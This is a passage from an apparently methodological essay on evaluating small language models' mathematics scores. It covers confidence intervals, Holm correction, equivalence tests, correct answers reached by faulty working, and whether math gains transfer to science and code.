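For four models, they drew 100 solutions per problem and calculated 25 separate scores from four solutions each. The scores clustered tightly. This shows that four attempts per problem control the noise from sampling answers, but not the noise from the choice of problems, which were the same each time. Comparing contests with different problems gives stronger evidence. The rankings of models on AIME, HMMT and a Carnegie Mellon contest had correlations above 0.8.

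Their models' scores on AIME 2025 run from 3% to 95%, however, and almost any test could put models with such a wide spread roughly in order. Nine models scored between 48% and 57%, and the ranges for their ranks all fall between 33rd and 43rd. Fine-tuned versions of a single small model are usually at least that close together. So both groups can be right, since a contest can distinguish a weak model from a strong one even if it can't distinguish a fine-tuned model from its base model.

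MathArena's intervals are also somewhat too narrow for claims about new problems. A score of 50% has an interval of ±8.9 points, which is what the formula gives for 120 independent questions, but there were only 30 questions with four attempts each. If the model's chances of solving the different questions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the interval should be about ±13 points. The permutation test also appears to treat each attempt as a separate observation, which would make the ranges of ranks too narrow.

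MathArena keeps adding harder material. The version described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes research-level questions and several contests that require proofs, which will matter more for the strongest models than for small ones. Balunovic and colleagues have also released the results on individual questions, so anyone can compare two models on the leaderboard with a paired test without running either model.

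### Testing many conditions at once

When two conditions don't differ, a test at the 5% threshold gives a false positive in one of every 20 comparisons on average. Someone who compares a baseline with 20 variants that are no different from it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. Comparing five checkpoints with a baseline on four benchmarks takes 20 tests.

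The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons, each needs a probability below 0.25%. Holm's method is less strict but limits the chance of any false alarm equally well. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest, tests the strongest of m against 5%/m, the next against 5%/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is looser still and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, which suits a first search through many variants.

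Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a free Python library for these tests, applied Holm's method to the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models' MMLU scores from Meta's Llama 3 report. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant at the 5% level alone but not after correction, including a 1.3-point gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and could not compare the models question by question, so a paired test might find that some of these gaps are real.

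Readers can sometimes make the correction themselves. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) compares four versions of a method for passing information between models against an older method, on four benchmarks that include MMLU-Redux. Nine of the 16 comparisons are marked significant, but the marks are uncorrected and come from one-sided tests, which halve the probability by looking only for improvement. Of those nine, the six strongest, on MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro, have probabilities below 0.1% and would survive Holm's correction, but the two weakest, between 1% and 5%, would not.

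Reducing the number of tests is often better. An evaluator can name one main comparison on one benchmark before seeing any results, then report everything else as exploratory.

### "No significant drop" and "no drop"

Developers often report that a compressed model's drop in score was not statistically significant. A small test can miss a real drop, as with the altered GSM8K questions, so this result does not show that compression did no harm.

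An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses the largest loss that would not matter in practice, such as 2 points, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. The claim of no meaningful change holds only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%.)

Suppose a model's MMLU score falls from 75% to 74%. On a sample of 700 questions, Wang's rule gives an interval from −3.7 to +1.7 points, so the true change could be a serious loss or a small gain. On all 14,042 questions, the interval is −1.6 to −0.4 points. The drop is statistically significant but small enough to pass the 2-point equivalence test.

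A benchmark's size limits which claims it can support. With one run per condition on MATH-500, the interval is about ±2.6 points, so no result can establish equivalence within 2 points. Ten runs narrow it to about ±1.4 on MATH-500, but on AIME it is still about ±8. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) applied a 2-point margin to its models, which were trained to write shorter solutions, after averaging five runs per question. AIME was also too small to confirm most of the reductions in solution length.

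*Steering Under Compression* (2026) set a 3-point margin in advance and allowed three verdicts: equivalent, meaningfully worse and inconclusive. The result for every individual model was inconclusive. Only the combined estimate for 8-bit compression, a mild form, had an interval inside the margin. Reporting the results this way is more useful than reporting "no significant drop" because it shows how little the individual tests could establish.

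Two conditions can also have equal scores but different results on many questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons using public per-question results and found that the median share of changed results was about five times the median change in accuracy. On MATH-500, a model that gains 12 questions and loses 14 drops only 0.4 points, but 26 of its results change. In a separate experiment with two compression methods, changing the sample of text used to tune the compression reversed their ranking in five of eight cases.

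### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison if the report states:

- the benchmark, its year or version, and the number of questions, especially if the evaluator used only a sample;
- the number of attempts per question, and the prompt, length limit, grader and sampling settings for each condition;
- each score with a standard error calculated from question averages, and separately the standard deviation between runs;
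- the difference between the conditions with a paired confidence interval and, for single attempts, the number of questions gained and lost;
- the test and its threshold, and how many comparisons the evaluator made, including unpublished ones;
- the smallest difference the test could detect or, for a claim of no change, the margin and when the evaluator chose it;
- the number of training runs behind each condition;
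- where to find the result of every attempt at every question, so that others can repeat the test.

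## What a mathematics score says about reasoning in general

A paired test can show that fine-tuning raised a model's MATH-500 score. Checking whether the model reached its answers by sound steps requires reading its working, and checking whether it improved at anything besides mathematics requires tests in other subjects.

### Correct answers with faulty working

The most detailed human check of a small model comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning. One version earned a reward for each correct final answer. The other earned a mark from a second model, which graded the whole solution against a marking scheme for that problem. Human graders then read the working behind 859 correct answers from the two versions:

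| Test | Correct answers | With faulty working |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 44 (14%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 (45%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) |

Mang and colleagues sorted 131 faulty solutions from the version trained on final answers and found a wide range of faults. In 34 of them the model skipped a condition, for example by dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. In 15 it made a mistake that could not affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|. A teacher would probably take off only a mark for these. Another 21 solutions generalised from a few cases, and 18 relied on an unproven assumption that happened to be true.

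The remaining 43 are more serious. In 22, a wrong method happened to give the right answer. In the other 21, the model jumped to the right answer from working that did not lead to it, which Mang and colleagues call a miracle step. If the mix of errors is similar on every test, the working does not support the answer in about 5% of MATH-500 solutions with correct answers and 13% of those on AIME 2024.

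These faults matter less for a comparison if they are equally common in both conditions. The graders found them in 38% of correct answers from the version trained on final answers and in 33% from the version trained directly on sound working, a gap that could be due to chance. Training on sound working therefore changed the share only a little, and comparing the two versions by final answers would not have been badly wrong.

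The choice of grader makes a bigger difference. Mang and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same solutions. Gemini caught 295 of the 304 solutions that people had marked as faulty, but it also rejected 93 that people had accepted, so the counts don't support the paper's description of its false positives as rare. On MATH-500 it flagged 94 solutions and people flagged 44, so a study with only the automatic judge would have reported a fault rate of 30% instead of 14%.

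Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also used human graders, and told them to ignore slips that did not affect the answer. They tested Llama models and Qwen's mathematics models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Faulty working was more common on harder tests, and more common in general models than in mathematics models. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower fault rate than Llama 3.1 70B, which skipped steps more often. A separate scoring model chose each solution from 256 attempts, so the rates may not apply to single attempts.

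In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders accepted the reasoning behind only 49.6% of 117 correct answers to competition problems. In one group of problems, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning. Together, the human-graded results suggest that faulty reasoning is a minor issue on MATH-500 and a large one on olympiad-style problems. The exact share of correct answers with faulty reasoning depends on how strict the graders are.

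The evidence for GSM8K is poor. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports faulty reasoning behind 44% of correct answers from Mistral-7B, 59% from Llama 3 8B and 63% from Qwen2.5-7B. Three language models scored each step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and Advani counted a solution as faulty if its average was below 0.8. A two-step solution with scores of 1 and 0.5 therefore counts as faulty. The three models' verdicts agreed reasonably well, but Advani did not compare them with human judgments.

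The result is also hard to reconcile with how GSM8K works. Across three tasks, Advani classed about 60% of flawed steps as calculation errors, a category that includes using the wrong number or fact. In a chain of grade-school sums, such an error nearly always changes the final answer. In the Apple project described earlier, about 99% of Gemma 2 9B's calculations on GSM8K were correct. The share of correct GSM8K answers reached through seriously wrong working is probably far below 44%, though nobody seems to have measured it with human graders on a current small model.

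### How a wrong method reaches the right integer

Models often reach an answer by computing a few small cases and extending the pattern. Joining every pair of points on a circle, for example, cuts it into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. A model that continues the pattern will answer 32 for six points, but the correct maximum is 31. On many contest problems the obvious pattern does hold, and the model gets full credit without a proof. Larger models do this too. Given a question about the 2,023rd row of a number triangle, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 found that row 21 matched row 1 and assumed that the cycle continued.

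A model can also reach a correct answer by guessing the special case in which a maximum occurs. One MATH problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B assumed that the curve touches its limits at 0, ½ and 1, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. It then checked that this curve stays within the limits, which proves that 17 is possible, but it did not show that 17 is the maximum. Wang and colleagues' graders marked the solution as faulty, although the answer is correct.

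The AIME's integer answers can also let a wrong solution match the correct answer by coincidence. When the true answer is a fraction m/n, the question usually asks for m + n. Mang and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates a probability of 9/20 when the true value is 7/22, both of which give 29 as the final answer.

A model can also remember the answer. On a 2022 AIME problem, Llama 3.1 70B wrote seven steps describing what it would calculate, calculated nothing, and then gave the correct answer, 245. It most likely remembered the answer, since the problem and its solution had been online for some time.

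Mang and colleagues tested for this by making their 4-billion-parameter model give only a final answer and collecting its 64 most likely candidates for each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. The candidates included the correct answer for 83% of problems on which the model had made a miracle step and 63% of problems with other faults.

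Mang and colleagues suspect memorised answers but accept that the evidence is only correlational. The gap between 83% and 63% is probably based on about 20 solutions, so it is only about two standard errors. The candidates for one problem, whose answer is 809, included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like rough estimation than recall. Memorisation is still a good explanation for part of the result, because Qwen3-4B-Base reproduced several AIME 2024 questions in the partial-prompt probe.

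### How much of a score can be luck

Pure guessing adds almost nothing to an AIME score. In Vollmer's runs on AIME 2026, the three weakest models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5-0.8B and OLMoE) got one of their 720 combined attempts right, about 0.1%, even though they surely guessed, matched patterns and skipped steps.

Better models can make better guesses. Suppose a model solves 12 of 30 problems and narrows each of the other 18 down to ten equally likely answers. Guessing among them would add 1.8 correct answers on average, raising its score from 40% to 46%. That is enough to matter in a close comparison, but most of the score still comes from problems the model solved.

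Repeated attempts help separate lucky guesses from reasoning. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a problem's answer, it will get at least six of eight attempts right in about one of every 40,000 sets of eight, so a result of seven out of eight can rule out luck. The model could still be recalling the answer, so the check works best on a contest held after the model's release. Repeated attempts also don't detect a flawed method that gives the right answer every time.

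On a new contest, a correct answer to a hard problem usually means that the model found the right structure, even if it did not justify every step. Students taking the AIME also guess from patterns and extreme cases, and they get full credit when they are right. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can find answers, but weaker evidence that it can prove them.

Pass@k is much more vulnerable to correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, because one lucky attempt is enough. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that discounting faulty solutions could lower a 62-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on MATH from 84.5% to as little as 68%. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, Mang and colleagues' version trained on final answers got at least one right answer on 58% of problems, but Gemini, acting as judge, accepted a solution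 on only 27%. Gemini is too strict, but that alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

### Why MathArena added proof contests

Balunovic and colleagues included the US and international olympiads in MathArena because unsupported answers earn no credit in a proof contest. The olympiad organisers don't publish marking schemes, so MathArena's experts write their own, with points for partial progress. Two graders independently mark each anonymised solution and explain their marks.

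GPT-5, which had scored 95% on AIME 2025, did best of six models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with 16 points out of 42 (38%), three short of a bronze medal. DeepSeek-R1-0528 got 2.9 points. Each model selected its best attempt out of 32, and one grader thought that scores would have been below 10% without this selection. Olympiad problems are also much harder than AIME problems, so lack of rigour does not account for the whole drop from 95% to 38%. Still, the graders saw faults that do not lower a score on final-answer tests. Grok 4 often gave an answer with hardly any explanation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that do not exist.

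Leading models have improved greatly since then, but this kind of test is still a poor fit for small ones. If a model with 671 billion parameters scored 7% in 2025, most small models would score near zero. Human grading is also slow. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges had to justify every verdict in writing, followed rules on how many omissions a correct proof may contain, and could abstain if they were unable to judge a proof.

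Automatic grading is cheaper and works well for averages. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a grader whose average marks for 14 models correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. It was less reliable on single solutions, often confusing incorrect proofs with partly correct ones, and the paper recommends using it alongside human checks. Asking a model only whether a proof is correct has the same problem as final-answer scoring, because the verdict is itself a final answer. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models did very well at judging proofs but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail.

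Reading a sample of ordinary solutions is a more practical way to compare two small models. A grader who doesn't know which model wrote each solution could read 50 with correct answers from each model. If about 30% have faulty working, the difference between the two models' percentages has a standard error of about 9 points, so this method will reveal a sharp decline in the quality of the working but not a slight one.

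### Scores on other contests, science and code

Balunovic and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC (the Carnegie Mellon contest), partly because their models range widely in ability. Among the 12 leading models in their main results, the rank correlation between AIME and CMIMC is only about 0.6.

All three contests ask for short answers to school-level problems, so the agreement says nothing about other subjects. Vollmer ran the same small models on science and code as well. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, LiveCodeBench has programming contest problems, and HumanEval+ asks for short Python functions. These are eight of the models (in %):

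| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3 | 76.3 | 17.1 | 74.4 |
| Metis-1.6 Logos | 67.5 | 55.1 | 24.6 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 52.0 | 34.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.7 | 61.6 | 42.3 | 79.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 0.6 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.3 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 14.2 | 51.0 | 9.1 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.0 | 31.8 | 43.4 | 54.9 |

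Qwen3.5-4B far outscores Gemma 3 12B on AIME and leads it by 37 points on GPQA, but trails it by 22 points on LiveCodeBench. Across 27 of Vollmer's 30 models, AIME 2026 scores have a rank correlation of 0.98 with scores on the HMMT held the same month, 0.83 with GPQA Diamond, 0.78 with HumanEval+ and 0.46 with LiveCodeBench.

Some of the LiveCodeBench scores are probably wrong. Olmo 3 7B solved one of what appear to be 175 problems, yet it got two thirds of HumanEval+ right. Gemma 3 4B has the highest LiveCodeBench score of the 27 models, yet it is 29 points behind Gemma 4 12B on HumanEval+. The harness probably failed to extract some models' programs, the same kind of failure that earlier lowered some models' mathematics scores. Leaving out Olmo raises the correlation only to 0.50, but several other scores may be affected, so HumanEval+ is more reliable. On that evidence, AIME predicts science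 and simple programming fairly well among small models.

A correlation across models does not show that one ability produces the other. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, a developer with more data, more compute and better methods will produce a model that is better at most things. The correlation is still useful for choosing between two developers' models, but it does not show whether fine-tuning that improves a model's mathematics will also improve its other abilities.

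### Does training on mathematics improve other reasoning?

The cleanest experiment would train a small model on mathematics alone and re-test it on science, code and logic. Vollmer's records for Praxis, the smaller Metis model, come fairly close. Vollmer tested it at several points during fine-tuning, including twice in the first stage, after 60 and 120 billion tokens, and again after a second stage of 80 billion. These are its scores with thinking on (in %):

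| Test | 60 billion | 120 billion | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 14.7 | 27.1 | 25.0 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 24.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.2 | 31.6 | 27.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 29.6 | 28.7 | 34.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 19.7 | 22.2 | 64.6 |
| BFCL (using tools) | 15.4 | 14.4 | 52.4 |

During the second half of the first stage, Praxis more than doubled its odds of solving an AIME problem but barely changed on science, general knowledge or tool use. The second stage greatly improved its instruction following and tool use but barely changed its AIME score. This evidence comes from one training run that was not designed to test transfer. GPQA is also a weak test because Praxis's score of 31% is only six points above guessing. MMLU-Pro has more room to show a change, but its score did not move with AIME either.

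Logos, the larger model, shows a similar imbalance. Vollmer ranks it second of the 30 models in mathematics, ninth in science and knowledge, 17th in code and tools, 18th in instruction following and 24th on long documents. Mathematics was only one part of its training data, but its strength there evidently did not bring its other abilities to the same level. Vollmer blames the weak results on thin training data in those subjects.

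Research on larger models is divided on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. In the work Tu and colleagues review, giving the original model as many attempts as the trained one often narrows the gap between them, which supports the second explanation. Some longer training runs, however, produced solutions that repeated sampling of the original model did not. According to one analysis they cite, reinforcement learning brought broad benefits in mathematics, code and science, while performance on logic puzzles and questions about tables improved when the training included such tasks.

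Tu and colleagues also compare models on factual questions. On questions that all the versions attempted, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct got 12.5% right, a version fine-tuned on a reasoning model's outputs got 10.5%, and one trained by reinforcement learning got 10.0%. With 32 billion parameters, all three versions scored between 17.1% and 17.5%. The flat accuracy is unsurprising, since training on mathematics shouldn't be expected to teach facts. But the reasoning versions left far fewer questions unanswered, with the number falling from 1,136 to about 100 in the smaller model. This matters more here because GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME don't penalize wrong answers, so a model can gain points on them by answering more questions without reasoning any better.

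Even within mathematics, an overall score can hide differences. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Atomic to Agentic*, tested large models on separate skills, such as planning a solution and finding the first wrong step in someone else's. They report that models with similar final-answer accuracy had quite different strengths and weaknesses across these skills. Some results look doubtful, though. Two strong reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.7, scored 7% and 8% on writing a plan, far below the 36% scored by the much weaker Llama 4 Scout, which suggests a problem with the format of their answers.

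### Three readings of the score

The best evidence that a mathematics score measures general reasoning ability is its correlation with scores on GPQA and HumanEval+. These correlations are unlikely to come only from the difference between models that write long chains of thought and models that don't, because the rank correlation with GPQA Diamond is still about 0.78 among the 11 models in Vollmer's runs that scored above 40% on AIME 2026. But a shared cause, such as a better-funded developer, would produce the same pattern. The correlations therefore support using mathematics scores to rank different models by general reasoning ability, but they provide hardly any evidence that a gain in mathematics from fine-tuning reflects a gain in general reasoning.

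Others think contest mathematics is a narrow skill. Results from the two Metis models support this view. So does the earlier finding that some gains on AIME 2024 vanish on AIME 2025, which suggests an even narrower skill. The evidence is thin because one researcher built both Metis models, with far less training data than their rivals had. A model with broader pretraining might benefit more from the same mathematics training.

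The score may also mostly reflect whether a model can and does think at length. Turning on thinking raised Logos's AIME score by 61 points, its GPQA Diamond score from 34.3% to 55.1% and its LiveCodeBench score from 13.7% to 24.6%. But its HumanEval+ score rose by only 2 points and its IFEval score by 1, and its score on finding information in a 4,000-token text fell from 84.5% to 68.3%. For Praxis, thinking raised the GPQA score by only 6 points and lowered the HumanEval+ score by 8. Thinking at length helps on problems with many steps, in science as well as mathematics, but it is not a general improvement. Longer thinking also cannot explain Praxis's progress between 60 and 120 billion tokens, because its AIME answers were about 64,000 tokens long at both points.

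I think the narrow reading and the thinking reading together explain most before-and-after gains on small models, and the general reading is a reasonable rule of thumb for comparing unrelated models. The narrow reading would be less plausible if several small models fine-tuned only on mathematics also improved on science and code.

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning improved reasoning in general by running both conditions on a science test and a coding test, with the same thinking setting as for the mathematics. GPQA Diamond and HumanEval+ are small, so one run per condition will reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The extended version of GPQA has 546 questions, which lowers that threshold to about 6 points.
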